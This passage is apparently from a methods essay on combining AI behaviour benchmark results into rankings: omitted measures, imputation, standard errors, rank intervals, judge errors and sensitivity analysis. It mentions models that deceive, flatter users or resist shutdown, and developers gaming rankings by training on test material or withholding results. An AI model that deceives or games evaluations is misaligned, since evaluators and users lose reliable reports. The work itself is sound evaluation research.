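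Leave-one-out analysis covers only behaviours that somebody has measured. For a behaviour outside the composite, the evaluator can still calculate how much better the trailing model would have to be at it. Suppose the missing measure deserves a weight of v, and the existing measures share the rest in their old proportions. The leader's advantage of d points shrinks to (1 − v) × d, while the trailing model gains v times its lead on the new measure. The order reverses if that lead is greater than

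d × (1 − v) ÷ v

A leads B by 1.33 points. If a fourth measure is added with equal weight, v is one quarter, and B overtakes A if it is more than 4 points better on that measure. The table shows the difference B would need for other leads and weights, with all measures scored from 0 to 100.

| Weight the missing measure deserves | Lead of 1.33 points | Lead of 5 points | Lead of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
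| 5% | 25.3 | 95 | Impossible |
| 10% | 12 | 45 | Impossible |
| 25% | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 5 | 20 |

This calculation can show that an omission doesn't matter. Prolific's test doesn't measure overconfidence, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leads GPT-5.2 on it by 90.0% to 87.1%. If overconfidence joined the 37 behaviours with 1/38 of the weight, GPT-5.2 would have to score 107 points higher on overconfidence to catch up, which is impossible on a percentage scale. If overconfidence became a seventh category with 1/7 of the weight, 17.4 points would be enough. Readers can therefore accept the order of the two models without a test of overconfidence if they consider it minor, but not if they think it matters as much as honesty.

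The bound does not show how the models would do on an unmeasured behaviour, but the evaluator can compare the required difference with the differences on the existing measures. A and B are 20, 19 and 3 points apart on the three measures, and two of these gaps are much larger than the required 4. If the missing behaviour is at all like the others and B does better on it, a reversal is a real possibility.

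With some assumptions, the evaluator can turn this into a rough probability. Suppose results on the missing measure are independent of the composite and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. B would then be more than 4 points ahead of A in 39% of cases. A positive correlation favours A, because a model that does well on the composite will probably do well on the missing measure too. But even with a correlation of 0.8, and a composite that also has a standard deviation of 10, B would overtake A in 28% of cases.

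So the general factor that Petrova and Burden found behind their behaviours does little to keep a narrow lead from being reversed when the missing measure is added. A lead of 10 points is much safer, because the trailing model would need to be 30 points better on the missing measure to catch up. That would happen in less than 2% of cases even if the measures were uncorrelated.

These figures assume the missing behaviour was picked at random. But behaviours are left out for particular reasons, some of which make a large hidden difference more likely.

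### Why behaviours go missing

Sometimes a behaviour is left out because nobody has built a test for it. MASK, for example, counts only explicit falsehoods, so a composite that relies on it doesn't measure misleading by omission. The evaluator can't fix this by changing the weights or formula, but can make a narrower claim. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that a benchmark score describes results on specific items, while people who use it to deploy a model or certify it as safe treat it as a measure of a hidden property. Readers are much more likely to do this with "safest model" than with "lowest average on six risk tests".

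Some evidence suggests that models can pass the usual tests and still behave badly in ways those tests don't cover. MIT Media Lab cites earlier research in which models that had passed conventional safety evaluations made things worse for users in most of the high-risk scenarios tried.

In other cases a test exists, but nearly all models get close to full marks, so removing it hardly affects the current order. If a new model later does worse on that behaviour, however, the ranking will not show it. The evaluator can guard against this by taking the test out of the average but still requiring every model to reach a minimum score on it.

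Unreliable tests are harder to deal with, because keeping one adds noise but removing it discards whatever it did measure. When outside experts reviewed a sample of ImpactBench, they judged the examples adequate in only 60.6% of assessments. MIT Media Lab used their ratings to refine the disputed definitions. This takes more work than deleting the measures, but it keeps the behaviours in the benchmark.

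Someone may also leave a behaviour out by choice, and that choice can produce a wide range of results. Rofin and colleagues looked for weights that would make a given system beat every rival in pairwise votes. On SuperGLUE, no system did so with equal weights, but Google's T5 could if the evaluator put all the weight on two of the scores, which amounts to leaving the others out. Of the 22 systems, 10 could win under some set of weights, so an evaluator who chose the weights after seeing the results could have put any of those 10 first.

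The random-draw assumption is least safe when someone deliberately leaves a behaviour out. A developer who withholds one result out of ten probably did not pick it at random.

### When some models have no result

Often only a few models lack a result, for instance because a developer withdrew access before the evaluator ran the last test. The evaluator can drop those models, drop the measure for all models, or fill in the missing values (imputation).

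Dropping models that lack a result gives buyers fewer options, and over time the ranking comes to include only models that are easy to test. Dropping the measure treats the remaining results fairly, but a single missing result then removes that behaviour from every model's score. If any of the three invented models lacked an honesty result and the evaluator therefore dropped honesty, A would win by 11.5 points.

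Filling in a missing value keeps every model and measure, but the score then depends on the rule for choosing the value. The table shows A's composite if its honesty result of 61 is missing, and B's if its result of 80 is missing.

| What the evaluator does | A without its honesty result | B without its honesty result |
|---|---|---|
| (True composite) | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Averages the other two measures | 83.0 | 71.5 |
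| Fills in the other models' average | 81.2 | 70.3 |
| Fills in the other models' worst result | 80.3 | 68.0 |
| Fills in zero | 55.3 | 47.7 |

Every rule except filling in zero raises A's score when its honesty result is missing and lowers B's when B's is missing. A is the least honest of the three, so any value taken from the others is too high for it. Even the lowest of their results, C's 75, is 14 points above A's own. B has the best result, and leaving it out drops B behind C into last place under each of these rules. A developer who knows the rule could run the test privately and withhold a bad result. Filling in zero removes that incentive but severely lowers the score of a model whose result is missing by accident.

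It is more honest, and more useful to readers, to report what the missing score leaves open than to impute it. Without an honesty score, A's composite could be anywhere from 55.3 to 88.7. A averages 11.5 points more than B on the other two measures, and honesty has a weight of one third. The reversal bound is therefore 23 points, meaning B ranks first only if it beats A by more than that on honesty. B scored 80, so A ranks first if its missing score is above 57.

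The evaluator could also predict the missing result from the model's other results, though the accuracy would depend on the behaviour. Petrova and Burden's general factor would predict deception well, but it would predict whether a model accepts shutdown little better than guessing.

Another option is to use a voting rule, which can skip a missing score instead of filling it in. To compare two models, the evaluator uses only the measures on which both have results. Rofin and colleagues tested this by randomly deleting scores from three benchmarks and checking how well the order of the top seven systems was preserved, averaged over 100 runs. They filled each gap with a median score when they used the arithmetic mean, but skipped the gaps when they used the Copeland rule or the Minimax rule, which ranks systems by their largest pairwise defeat.

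Copeland kept the order most stable on GLUE and SuperGLUE. On VALUE, a benchmark of video understanding, it did about as well as the mean, while Minimax did worst. The systems on VALUE had very similar scores, so Minimax ranked them as nearly tied, and a single missing score could change their order.

Random deletion is a mild test, though, because real gaps are rarely random. In VALUE itself, human participants had results on only six of the 11 tasks. The voting rules skipped the other five and ranked humans above every system. Perhaps humans would have won on all 11, but results from six tasks aren't enough to establish that.

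A developer could exploit the same feature. Model C loses to both A and B by two votes to one. If its developer withheld its overconfidence result, C would tie with both. An evaluator who skips missing results should therefore require a minimum number of shared measures and show how many each comparison used.

### What omission does to developers' effort

Leaving out a behaviour can change the order of existing models. It may also affect how the next models behave, because developers respond to rankings. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat this as a game between a designer who publishes weights and a lab that then decides where to put its effort. They adapt a theory by economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents who divide their effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

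The game runs as follows:

1. The designer announces a weight for each test, and the score is the weighted sum of the results.
2. The lab chooses how much to do of each activity, such as fine-tuning the model on example replies. An activity can affect several tests, and its cost rises with the square of the effort.
3. Chance also affects the results, and the lab dislikes risk.
4. The lab increases each activity until a little more of it would cost as much as it adds to the score.

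In this model, performance on the tests equals M × v, where v is the list of weights and M is a table of how much each result improves per unit of weight on each test. Each weight is the strength of a reward, so the weights need not add up to 100%.

The entries of M that link two different tests determine what happens to a behaviour with no weight. Suppose the designer puts one unit of weight on sycophancy and none on honesty, and sycophancy results improve by 2 points as a result. The figures are invented. The last column follows from the model if users value both behaviours equally, honesty cannot be scored and there is no random variation.

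| Effect of work on sycophancy | Change in sycophancy results | Change in honesty | Best weight for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on honesty | +2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Also improves honesty | +2 | +1 | 1.5 |
| Sets honesty back | +2 | −1 | 0.5 |

When a ranking scores sycophancy but leaves out honesty, work on reducing sycophancy could set honesty back if the two compete for the same staff and computing time, or if the training has side effects. In that case, the designer should reward reductions in sycophancy only half as strongly as they would otherwise deserve. If the same training improves both, leaving out honesty does less harm, and the designer can reward reductions in sycophancy more strongly.

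When the designer can score every behaviour, Haupt and colleagues derive the weights that do the most good after subtracting the lab's costs and the burden of risk. For a single test, the formula is

best weight = x × w ÷ (x + r × s)

Here w is how much society values the behaviour, x is how easily the lab can improve it, s is the variance that chance adds to the result, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. If w is 1 and x is 4, the best weight is 0.8 when r × s is 1, 0.5 when it is 4 and 0.25 when it is 12. A noisier test gets less weight, but never zero as long as the behaviour matters and the lab can improve it. This is an argument against deleting an unreliable test, because deleting it sets its weight to zero.

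The formula is less suitable for buyers. A behaviour that no lab knows how to improve has an x of 0 and gets no weight, because rewarding it would achieve nothing. But a hospital would still want to know which model is less likely to deceive patients, even if no developer can fix the problem. The same composite may therefore not inform buyers and motivate developers equally well.

Haupt and colleagues estimated the inputs to their formula for a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance on 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning (training by reward) was cheapest for 35.4%, and a longer initial training run was cheapest for 14.3%. Improving performance on questions in the last group cost a median of 29 times as much as on those that fine-tuning could fix. They infer that a lab would focus on the questions that are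 cheapest to improve on if all questions had equal weight. Something similar may happen with conduct, where teaching a model to stop praising every idea is probably cheaper than making it reliably honest under pressure.

That remains a prediction, since Haupt and colleagues did not observe how any lab responded to a change of weights. Their estimates come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They based their measure of what society values on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to help with. They acknowledge that this leaves out consumers and effects on safety, among other things.

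### How many tests a developer must train on

A developer can also train a model on the test material, which can raise its score without improving its conduct. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko et al.) gives a simple formula for how many tests it takes to reach first place this way under the arithmetic mean. A model that trails the leader by an average of d points across m tests needs a total gain of m × d points. The developer starts with the test that has the most room for improvement and continues until the gains add up to that total.

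Model C's average across the three measures is 3.67 points below Model A's, so it needs 11 more points in total to catch up. It could gain up to 21 on sycophancy, 25 on honesty or 38 on overconfidence, so training on any one of them could put it first. In Prolific's ranking, GPT-5.2 would need to pass about 26 more of the 904 scenarios to catch Claude 4.5 Sonnet, while Mistral Large 3, in last place, would need to pass about 427 more.

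Gordienko and colleagues applied their method to 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. A typical model had to train on 16 subjects to reach first place under the arithmetic mean, 29 under pairwise majority and 44.5 under mean win rate. Models near the top needed far fewer. Under the arithmetic mean, three of the 22 models (14%) could come first by training on at most five subjects. Under mean win rate, only one model (5%) could, and it must be the model already in first place, since that model needs no extra training.

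A composite that leaves out behaviours is easier to rig because a developer needs to train on fewer tests. Suppose a developer's model trails by 5 points and could gain 30 on any test. To catch up, the developer would have to train it on one test if the composite averages six, or on seven if it averages 37. The share of the tests is about the same, but obtaining and using seven sets of test material takes more work, and outsiders are more likely to notice.

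These counts assume that training on a test produces a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere. Gordienko and colleagues say this assumption favours the developer, since leaked test material may help only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. Side effects seem especially likely when the test measures conduct. In Gringras's experiments, for example, forceful instructions to avoid bias made models overcautious. A broad composite would pick up some of the damage that a narrow one could miss.

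Resistance to rigging is only one consideration in choosing a ranking method. HELM, a well-known set of benchmarks from Stanford, originally ranked models by mean win rate, but a 2025 edition switched to the mean score, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

### What developers choose to show

Developers choose which results to feature when they release a model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. None of the 231 benchmarks they found addressed bias, potential harms or safety. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements.

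Baack and colleagues examined press releases and company blogs but excluded model cards, the more technical documents in which developers usually report safety tests. Their result therefore shows that behaviour was missing from the most public comparisons, but developers may still have tested it. The study also did not measure effort. A developer may work hard on honesty because of its customers, the law or its own convictions, even if no announcement mentions it. Still, the finding supports fargento's complaint that the tables buyers see have no column for behaviour.

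Adding such a column would not be enough if each developer filled it with a different test. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models. In the invented example, A's developer could publish its sycophancy result and B's developer its honesty result, and both could truthfully claim first place.

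Developers were also slow to drop a test after criticism. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam in Baack and colleagues' data came after that estimate.

Baack and colleagues classify Humanity's Last Exam as a test of knowledge and reasoning, but the Risk Index uses the same exam to measure overconfidence. With little extra work, a developer that already runs the exam could ask the model for a confidence level with each answer and publish the calibration error next to the score.

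## Showing how certain a ranking is

A published ranking gives each model one place, but the order could have come out differently for three reasons:

- Another set of test cases, written to test the same behaviours, would have given slightly different results.
- The model might have answered the same prompts differently on another run, or the judge might have scored the transcripts differently or wrongly.
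- Another evaluator might have chosen other scales, weights, formulas or measures.

An ordinary error bar covers the first source of uncertainty and the random part of the second. Evaluators calculate it from how much a model's results vary from case to case, and lucky answers and stray verdicts add to that variation. Liu and Ren warn that their intervals contain no variation between answers to the same prompt, because they ran each prompt only once. That seems too pessimistic, since random differences between answers also add to the spread across their 104 items. But evaluators can't tell from a single run how much of the spread comes from those differences, or whether something shifted the whole run, such as a provider's unannounced update. An ordinary error bar also leaves out the judge's consistent mistakes and all of the designer's choices.

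### The standard error of a composite

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured result and the result that an unlimited supply of similar cases would give. For a pass rate p from n independent cases, it is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). Suppose each measure tests each of the invented models A, B and C on 200 independent cases. A's 61% on honesty then has a standard error of √(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 200), or about 3.4 percentage points.

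The standard error of a weighted mean is the square root of its variance:

variance = Σ wᵢ² × sᵢ² + 2 × Σ wᵢ × wⱼ × cᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the weight of a measure, sᵢ is its standard error, and cᵢⱼ is the covariance between the errors on two measures, with each pair counted once. If no two measures share cases, the covariances are zero. A's composite then has a standard error of √(2.1² + 3.4² + 3.0²) ÷ 3 = 1.7 points, and B's and C's are both 1.8.

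The covariances matter when an evaluator scores the same conversation for several behaviours. If a conversation in which A lies is also more likely to be one in which it flatters the user, A's errors on the two measures no longer cancel as well. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of measures, A's standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.1. (This is a correlation across one model's conversations. It can differ from the correlation across models that shows whether behaviours belong together.)

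When two models are tested on separate cases, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. A leads B by 1.3 points with a standard error of 2.4, so the 95% interval for the lead runs from −3.5 to 6.1. If every possible difference was equally plausible before the test (a flat prior), the probability that A is truly ahead is about 71%. An evaluator who knew that such models typically differ by only about 2 points would put it nearer 63%. For a 1.3-point lead to be twice its standard error, the test would have to include about 2,700 cases per measure.

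### Shared cases and related cases

Evaluators can often shrink the standard error without writing more cases, by giving every model the same ones. Hard cases then lower both models' scores, and this common effect drops out of the difference:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose A and B face the same 200 sycophancy cases. Both pass 138 and both fail 18. A alone passes 42, and B alone passes 2. The 20-point difference depends only on the 44 cases where their results differ, and its standard error is √(44 − 40² ÷ 200) ÷ 200, or 3.0 points. The standard error would be 3.9 points if the two models had faced separate cases. Across all three measures, a correlation of 0.4 between the two models' results would reduce the standard error of A's composite lead from 2.4 to 1.9 and raise the probability that A is ahead from 71% to 76%.

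*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models' scores, the standard error of that difference, and the correlation between the scores. Readers can't calculate a paired standard error from two separate error bars, so publishing only those loses much of the benefit of testing both models on the same cases.

Related cases have the opposite effect. If an evaluator writes 20 situations and rewords each one ten times, a model that lies in one version will probably lie in others, so 200 results contain less information than they seem to. With m versions per situation and a correlation of r between versions, the standard error grows by a factor of

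√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.3. The 200 cases give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the standard error of A's lead rises to 5.7 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's similar finding that typical published standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to A and B, the true standard error of the lead would be between 4.1 and 6.1 points.

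Running each case several times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between answers to the same case. Suppose half the variance in A's honesty results comes from this variation and half from differences between cases. Five runs per case would cut the standard error from 3.4 to 2.7 points, but no number of runs could bring it below 2.4. After a few runs per case, new cases are a better use of the budget.

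In a ranking of developers, results are also related because many answers come from the same model. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) compared six developers on 18 dimensions, including several kinds of sycophancy. Each developer contributed several hundred answers per dimension, but from only three or four models. Bosnjakovic acknowledges that this makes the significance tests too likely to find a difference, and therefore requires a difference to be both statistically significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations. Of 230 pairs, 79 met both conditions.

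Removing one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, would move Meta from fifth to third on false balance (treating two sides as equal when the evidence favours one). On overconfidence, no pair of developers met both conditions, and the averages ranged only from 1.85 to 1.98 on a five-point scale. Bosnjakovic still ranks the developers from first to fifth on overconfidence, and those ranks count as much in each developer's average rank as the ranks on sycophancy, where the differences are much clearer.

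### Resampling the ranks

A standard error describes a score, but readers of a leaderboard usually want to know about places. The most common method is the bootstrap, which imitates a repeat of the test by drawing new samples from the existing results:

1. Draw 200 cases at random from the 200 sycophancy cases, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for honesty and overconfidence.
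2. Recalculate the pass rates, the composite scores and the order.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often each model takes each place.

If the models faced the same cases, the evaluator should draw the same ones for all of them, to keep the benefit of pairing. If cases come in groups, such as rewordings of one situation, the evaluator should draw whole groups. For A, B and C with separate cases, the shares come to approximately:

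| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 27% | 5% |
| B | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| C | 4% | 17% | 79% |

Cutting off the rarest 2.5% at either end of these shares gives a 95% interval for each model's rank, but the interval is too narrow when there are many close competitors. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, show that the method breaks down when some of the true scores are nearly tied. For A, B and C, the intervals would leave all three places open to every model.

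Rank intervals from resampling can be too narrow because resampling treats the observed gaps between models as real and adds new noise around them. Suppose 24 models are practically equal, and one of them scores two standard errors above the average by luck. That model would finish in the top half in nearly every resample, although its true place could be anywhere from 1st to 24th. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) proves that such intervals can fail whenever a ranking has more than two entries. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using them at all, because institutions in a ranking tend to be close together.

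Hall and Miller address this by drawing fewer cases than the test contains, which makes the resamples noisier and less sensitive to small gaps. In simple settings, the best number to draw grows with the square root of the number of cases in the test, but it also depends on quantities that are hard to estimate. The table above is still useful for showing how easily the order changes, but it doesn't guarantee the true ranks.

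### Comparing many models at once

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean a tie. If the two results are independent and have the same standard error s, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 × s apart. But the standard error of the difference is only 1.4 × s, so a gap of 2.8 × s is significant at the 5% level. If both models were tested on the same cases, an even smaller gap may be significant.

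In a long ranking, the same test can be too lenient. Twenty-four models form 276 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 14 false differences on average if all the models were equally good. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. A difference then has to reach 3.7 standard errors (5.3 × s) instead of 2.0, so two models' intervals can be clearly separate even though the difference between them is not statistically significant.

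Liu and Ren's ranking shows how easily intervals mislead. Liu and Ren defend only two boundaries between tiers, after third and sixth place, because they say the intervals there do not overlap. But their published intervals for sixth and seventh place, 0.530 to 0.684 and 0.418 to 0.589, do overlap. This overlap doesn't prove that the two models are tied. Judging from the intervals, the gap between them is about 1.9 standard errors if their results are independent, and a paired comparison on the shared items might well find a difference. The gap between third and fourth place is about 3.3 standard errors, which is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 28 pairs.

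Mogstad and colleagues build intervals for ranks from the differences between scores. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for every difference, wide enough that all the intervals are right at once with 95% confidence.
2. For each entry, count the rivals that are certainly better and the rivals that are certainly worse, meaning that the interval for the difference excludes zero.
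3. The best possible rank is one more than the number of better rivals. The worst possible rank is the total number of entries minus the number of worse rivals.

They illustrate this with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well poor children do as adults. Trenton came third, but only Linton was certainly better and only Albany certainly worse, so its true rank could be anything from 2 to 4. The free software package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) implements the method. It finds the required width by simulating data sets and taking the largest error among all the differences in each one. For three models with similar standard errors, the threshold is about 2.3 standard errors instead of 2.0.

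None of the gaps between A, B and C reaches that threshold with 200 cases per measure. The largest, between A and C, is 1.5 standard errors, so all three models have a rank interval of 1 to 3. With 2,000 cases per measure, A and B would both lead C by at least the threshold, so C would be third. A's lead over B would be only 1.7 standard errors, so both would have a rank interval of 1 to 2.

Mogstad and colleagues found that adding entries can make a ranking much less informative. The rank intervals for the 50 most populous areas were narrow, but they became much wider when the ranking included every area or used smaller neighbourhoods. The same could happen on a leaderboard that lists every version of every model, especially if most versions have similar scores.

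Petrova and Burden applied the Bonferroni correction to Prolific's 24 models and found that 216 of the 276 pairs differed. This is a good result, but the other 60 pairs matter a great deal to anyone choosing between neighbours. The models in 6th to 18th place span only 0.55 points on the five-point scale. If the 60 unresolved pairs are those with the closest average scores, they are the pairs within 0.18 points of each other, and 42 of them lie between 6th and 18th place. The method of Mogstad and colleagues would then give these rank intervals:

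| Model | Average score | Place by average score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.66 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.00 | 6 | 6–7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 3.72 | 11 | 7–15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.69 | 13 | 7–16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2.92 | 24 | 23–24 |

The ranking therefore reliably shows which models belong near the top and bottom, but Grok 4.1 could belong up to four places higher or lower. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their order held up only when the analysis accounted for both the pairing of questions and the number of comparisons.

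### When the judge is wrong

Petrova and Burden also had five human raters score each of 50 scenarios. On these, their judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average human score, with a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.91. The judge's score differed from the human average by a mean of 0.54 points, almost as much as the gap between 6th and 18th place.

The effect of an error of that size depends on whether it is random. Independent errors averaging 0.54 points would mostly cancel out over 904 scenarios, leaving an error of about 0.02 points in a model's average score. An error that the judge repeats in every transcript would not cancel out, however many scenarios the evaluator adds. The correlation can't be used to tell which kind of error the judge makes, because it would still be 0.84 if the judge gave every transcript half a point too much.

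If the judge scores every model too high by the same amount, the order by average score stays the same. The order by pass rate may change, because models differ in how many of their transcripts fall just below the pass mark.

A judge that makes mistakes at the same rate for every model can still change the order of a composite. Suppose the judge in the honesty test wrongly passes 10% of lies and wrongly fails 5% of honest replies, whichever model wrote them. The measured pass rate is then

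measured rate = 10 + 0.85 × true rate

The unreliable judge shrinks every true gap on honesty by 15%, which in effect reduces the weight of honesty in the composite. B's measured lead of 19 points over A would correspond to a true lead of 22.4, and A's composite lead would fall from 1.3 points to (20 − 22.4 + 3) ÷ 3 = 0.2. If the judge's two error rates add up to more than 17.4%, B has the higher true composite.

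An evaluator who knows the error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true pass rate, but estimating those error rates takes many human ratings. If people checked 25 lies and 25 honest replies and found the error rates above, the total of 15% would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to show whether A or B leads.

A judge may also score a particular model too highly, for instance because of that model's style. Giving A four points too many on honesty would account for its whole lead over B. In Prolific's ranking, an extra 0.1 points would move GPT-4o from 13th to 10th place by average score. A check on 50 transcripts could easily miss this bias, since an even split over 24 models would leave about two for each.

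Comparing several judges helps, and Petrova and Burden found no sign that Claude Opus 4.5 favoured its own family. But they point out that language models may share blind spots, particularly for subtle misconduct that the most advanced models also fail to recognise. Agreement between three judges is weak evidence against an error that all three would make. The evaluator should publish the ranking under each judge separately and have people rate enough transcripts from each leading model to compare the judge's errors across those models.

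### Changing every choice together

The designer's choices have no standard error, because nobody draws them at random, but the evaluator can still show how much the ranking depends on them. Tests that change one choice at a time may miss effects that appear only when several choices change together. In the invented example, replacing the mean with closeness to a perfect score puts B first, and switching to min-max scaling leaves A first. Making both changes also leaves A first, so the effect of the rule depends on the scaling, which the two separate tests don't show.

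Global sensitivity analysis varies all the choices together. The evaluator lists the defensible options for each choice, recalculates the ranking for every combination (or for a large random sample of them) and records each model's range of ranks. For A, B and C, the options might be:

- Scaling: the original percentages or min-max
- Weights: equal or double for honesty
- Rule: the mean or closeness to a perfect score
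- Measures: all three, or any two of them

These make 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 versions. B comes first in 15, A in 11 and C in 6. Each model comes last in at least one version, so all three have ranks ranging from 1 to 3.

The next step is to find out which choices cause the variation. Take as the outcome whether A comes first, scored as 1 or 0. For each choice, the evaluator averages the outcome over all the versions that share an option. A comes first in every version without honesty, in 37.5% of those with all three measures, and in none of those without sycophancy or without overconfidence. The share of the variance that a choice explains by itself is

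share = variance of these averages ÷ variance of the outcome over all versions

A second figure, the total share, also includes the effects that a choice has only in combination with others. The evaluator calculates it by holding all the other choices fixed, measuring how much the outcome still varies, and averaging this over every setting of the other choices.

| Choice | Share by itself | Total share |
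|---|---|---|
| Measures included | 74% | 94% |
| Weights | 4% | 21% |
| Scaling | 0.4% | 7% |
| Rule | 0.4% | 7% |

The total shares add up to more than 100% because a joint effect counts towards every choice involved in it. Here, the choice of behaviours matters far more than any other, so an evaluator with a limited budget for consulting users should ask them about the list of behaviours before the formulas. The OECD handbook calculates the same two measures, known as Sobol' indices, for its example, an index of technological achievement.

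The result depends on which options the evaluator allows. If the evaluator removes the eight of 32 versions that leave out honesty, because nobody would publish such a ranking, A comes first in only 3 of the remaining 24. If the evaluator requires all three behaviours, B leads in five versions, A in three and C in none. The counts are therefore not probabilities, and the evaluator should publish the list of options next to them. As with fixed anchors, the evaluator should settle the list before seeing any results.

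An evaluator can combine this analysis with the bootstrap by recalculating all the versions in every resample. It is still better to report the two kinds of uncertainty separately, because more test cases can reduce sampling uncertainty but do not affect disagreements about what to measure.

### Ways to publish the uncertainty

Tiers are the easiest format to read, but their boundaries are partly arbitrary. In Prolific's ranking, GPT-OSS 120B is 0.16 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is 0.15 points ahead of Llama 4 Maverick. If gaps of up to 0.18 points count as ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro is tied with both of the other models, but they are not tied with each other. A tier boundary on either side of Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore separates it from a model it is tied with.

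Rank intervals avoid arbitrary boundaries and show how precisely the test determines each model's rank. They don't show the size of the differences between models. A, B and C all have the interval 1–3, so a reader may conclude that they behave alike, even though A lies almost twice as often as B.

An evaluator can also publish the share of possible weightings under which each model comes first, which is 57% for A, 40% for B and 3% for C. This helps readers who disagree about values, but the figures look like the bootstrap shares of 68%, 28% and 4%, which describe a different kind of uncertainty. Without clear labels, readers will probably interpret both as the probability that a model is best.

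Profiles, such as MIT Media Lab's coloured wheel and Nutrition Label, keep the behaviours separate, and readers of these two can trace any score to the conversations behind it. However, a buyer comparing ten models on 14 areas has 140 results to consider. Adjustable weights let readers combine these results into their own ranking, but the ranking needs new error bars each time they change a weight.

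There is little evidence about which format people understand best. MIT Media Lab says that anyone from a parent to a teacher can read a model's profile at a glance, but its announcement describes no test of this. Liu and Ren's mistake about their own intervals suggests that even specialists can misread error bars. An evaluator could test the formats by showing each one to a group of buyers and asking which model lies least often and whether A is certainly better than B overall. If many people say that A is certainly better, the format needs to change.

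### A specimen report for A, B and C

The best solution is probably to publish a profile first, with the overall ranking and its uncertainty underneath. The profile for the invented models, with 200 separate cases per measure, would look like this. Each figure is the percentage of tests passed, with its 95% margin of error.

| Model | Sycophancy | Honesty | Overconfidence | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
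| A | 90 ± 4 | 61 ± 7 | 76 ± 6 | 75.7 ± 3.3 |
| B | 70 ± 6 | 80 ± 6 | 73 ± 6 | 74.3 ± 3.5 |
| C | 79 ± 6 | 75 ± 6 | 62 ± 7 | 72.0 ± 3.5 |

A second table would describe the overall order:

| Model | Published rank | 95% rank interval | First place in resampled tests | First place across weightings | First place in 32 designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1–3 | 68% | 57% | 11 |
| B | 2 | 1–3 | 28% | 40% | 15 |
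| C | 3 | 1–3 | 4% | 3% | 6 |

The accompanying text could be short:

- Findings: A resists flattery better than B and C but lies more often than both. C gives confidently wrong answers more often than A. The tests do not establish an overall order.
- Weights: B overtakes A if honesty counts for more than 37.7% and the other two behaviours share the rest equally.
- Measures: a different model comes first depending on which behaviour is left out.
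- Judge: the margins of error exclude consistent mistakes by the judge. An advantage of 4 points for A on honesty would cancel its overall lead over B.
- Scope: the tests do not cover other behaviours, such as resistance to jailbreaks or acceptance of shutdown.

The findings about single behaviours hold after a Bonferroni correction for all nine comparisons between the models. Five of the nine differences remain significant. A leads B and C on sycophancy, trails both on honesty, and leads C on overconfidence. The overall order is uncertain because A's lead over B on sycophancy and its deficit to B on honesty almost cancel out in the average.
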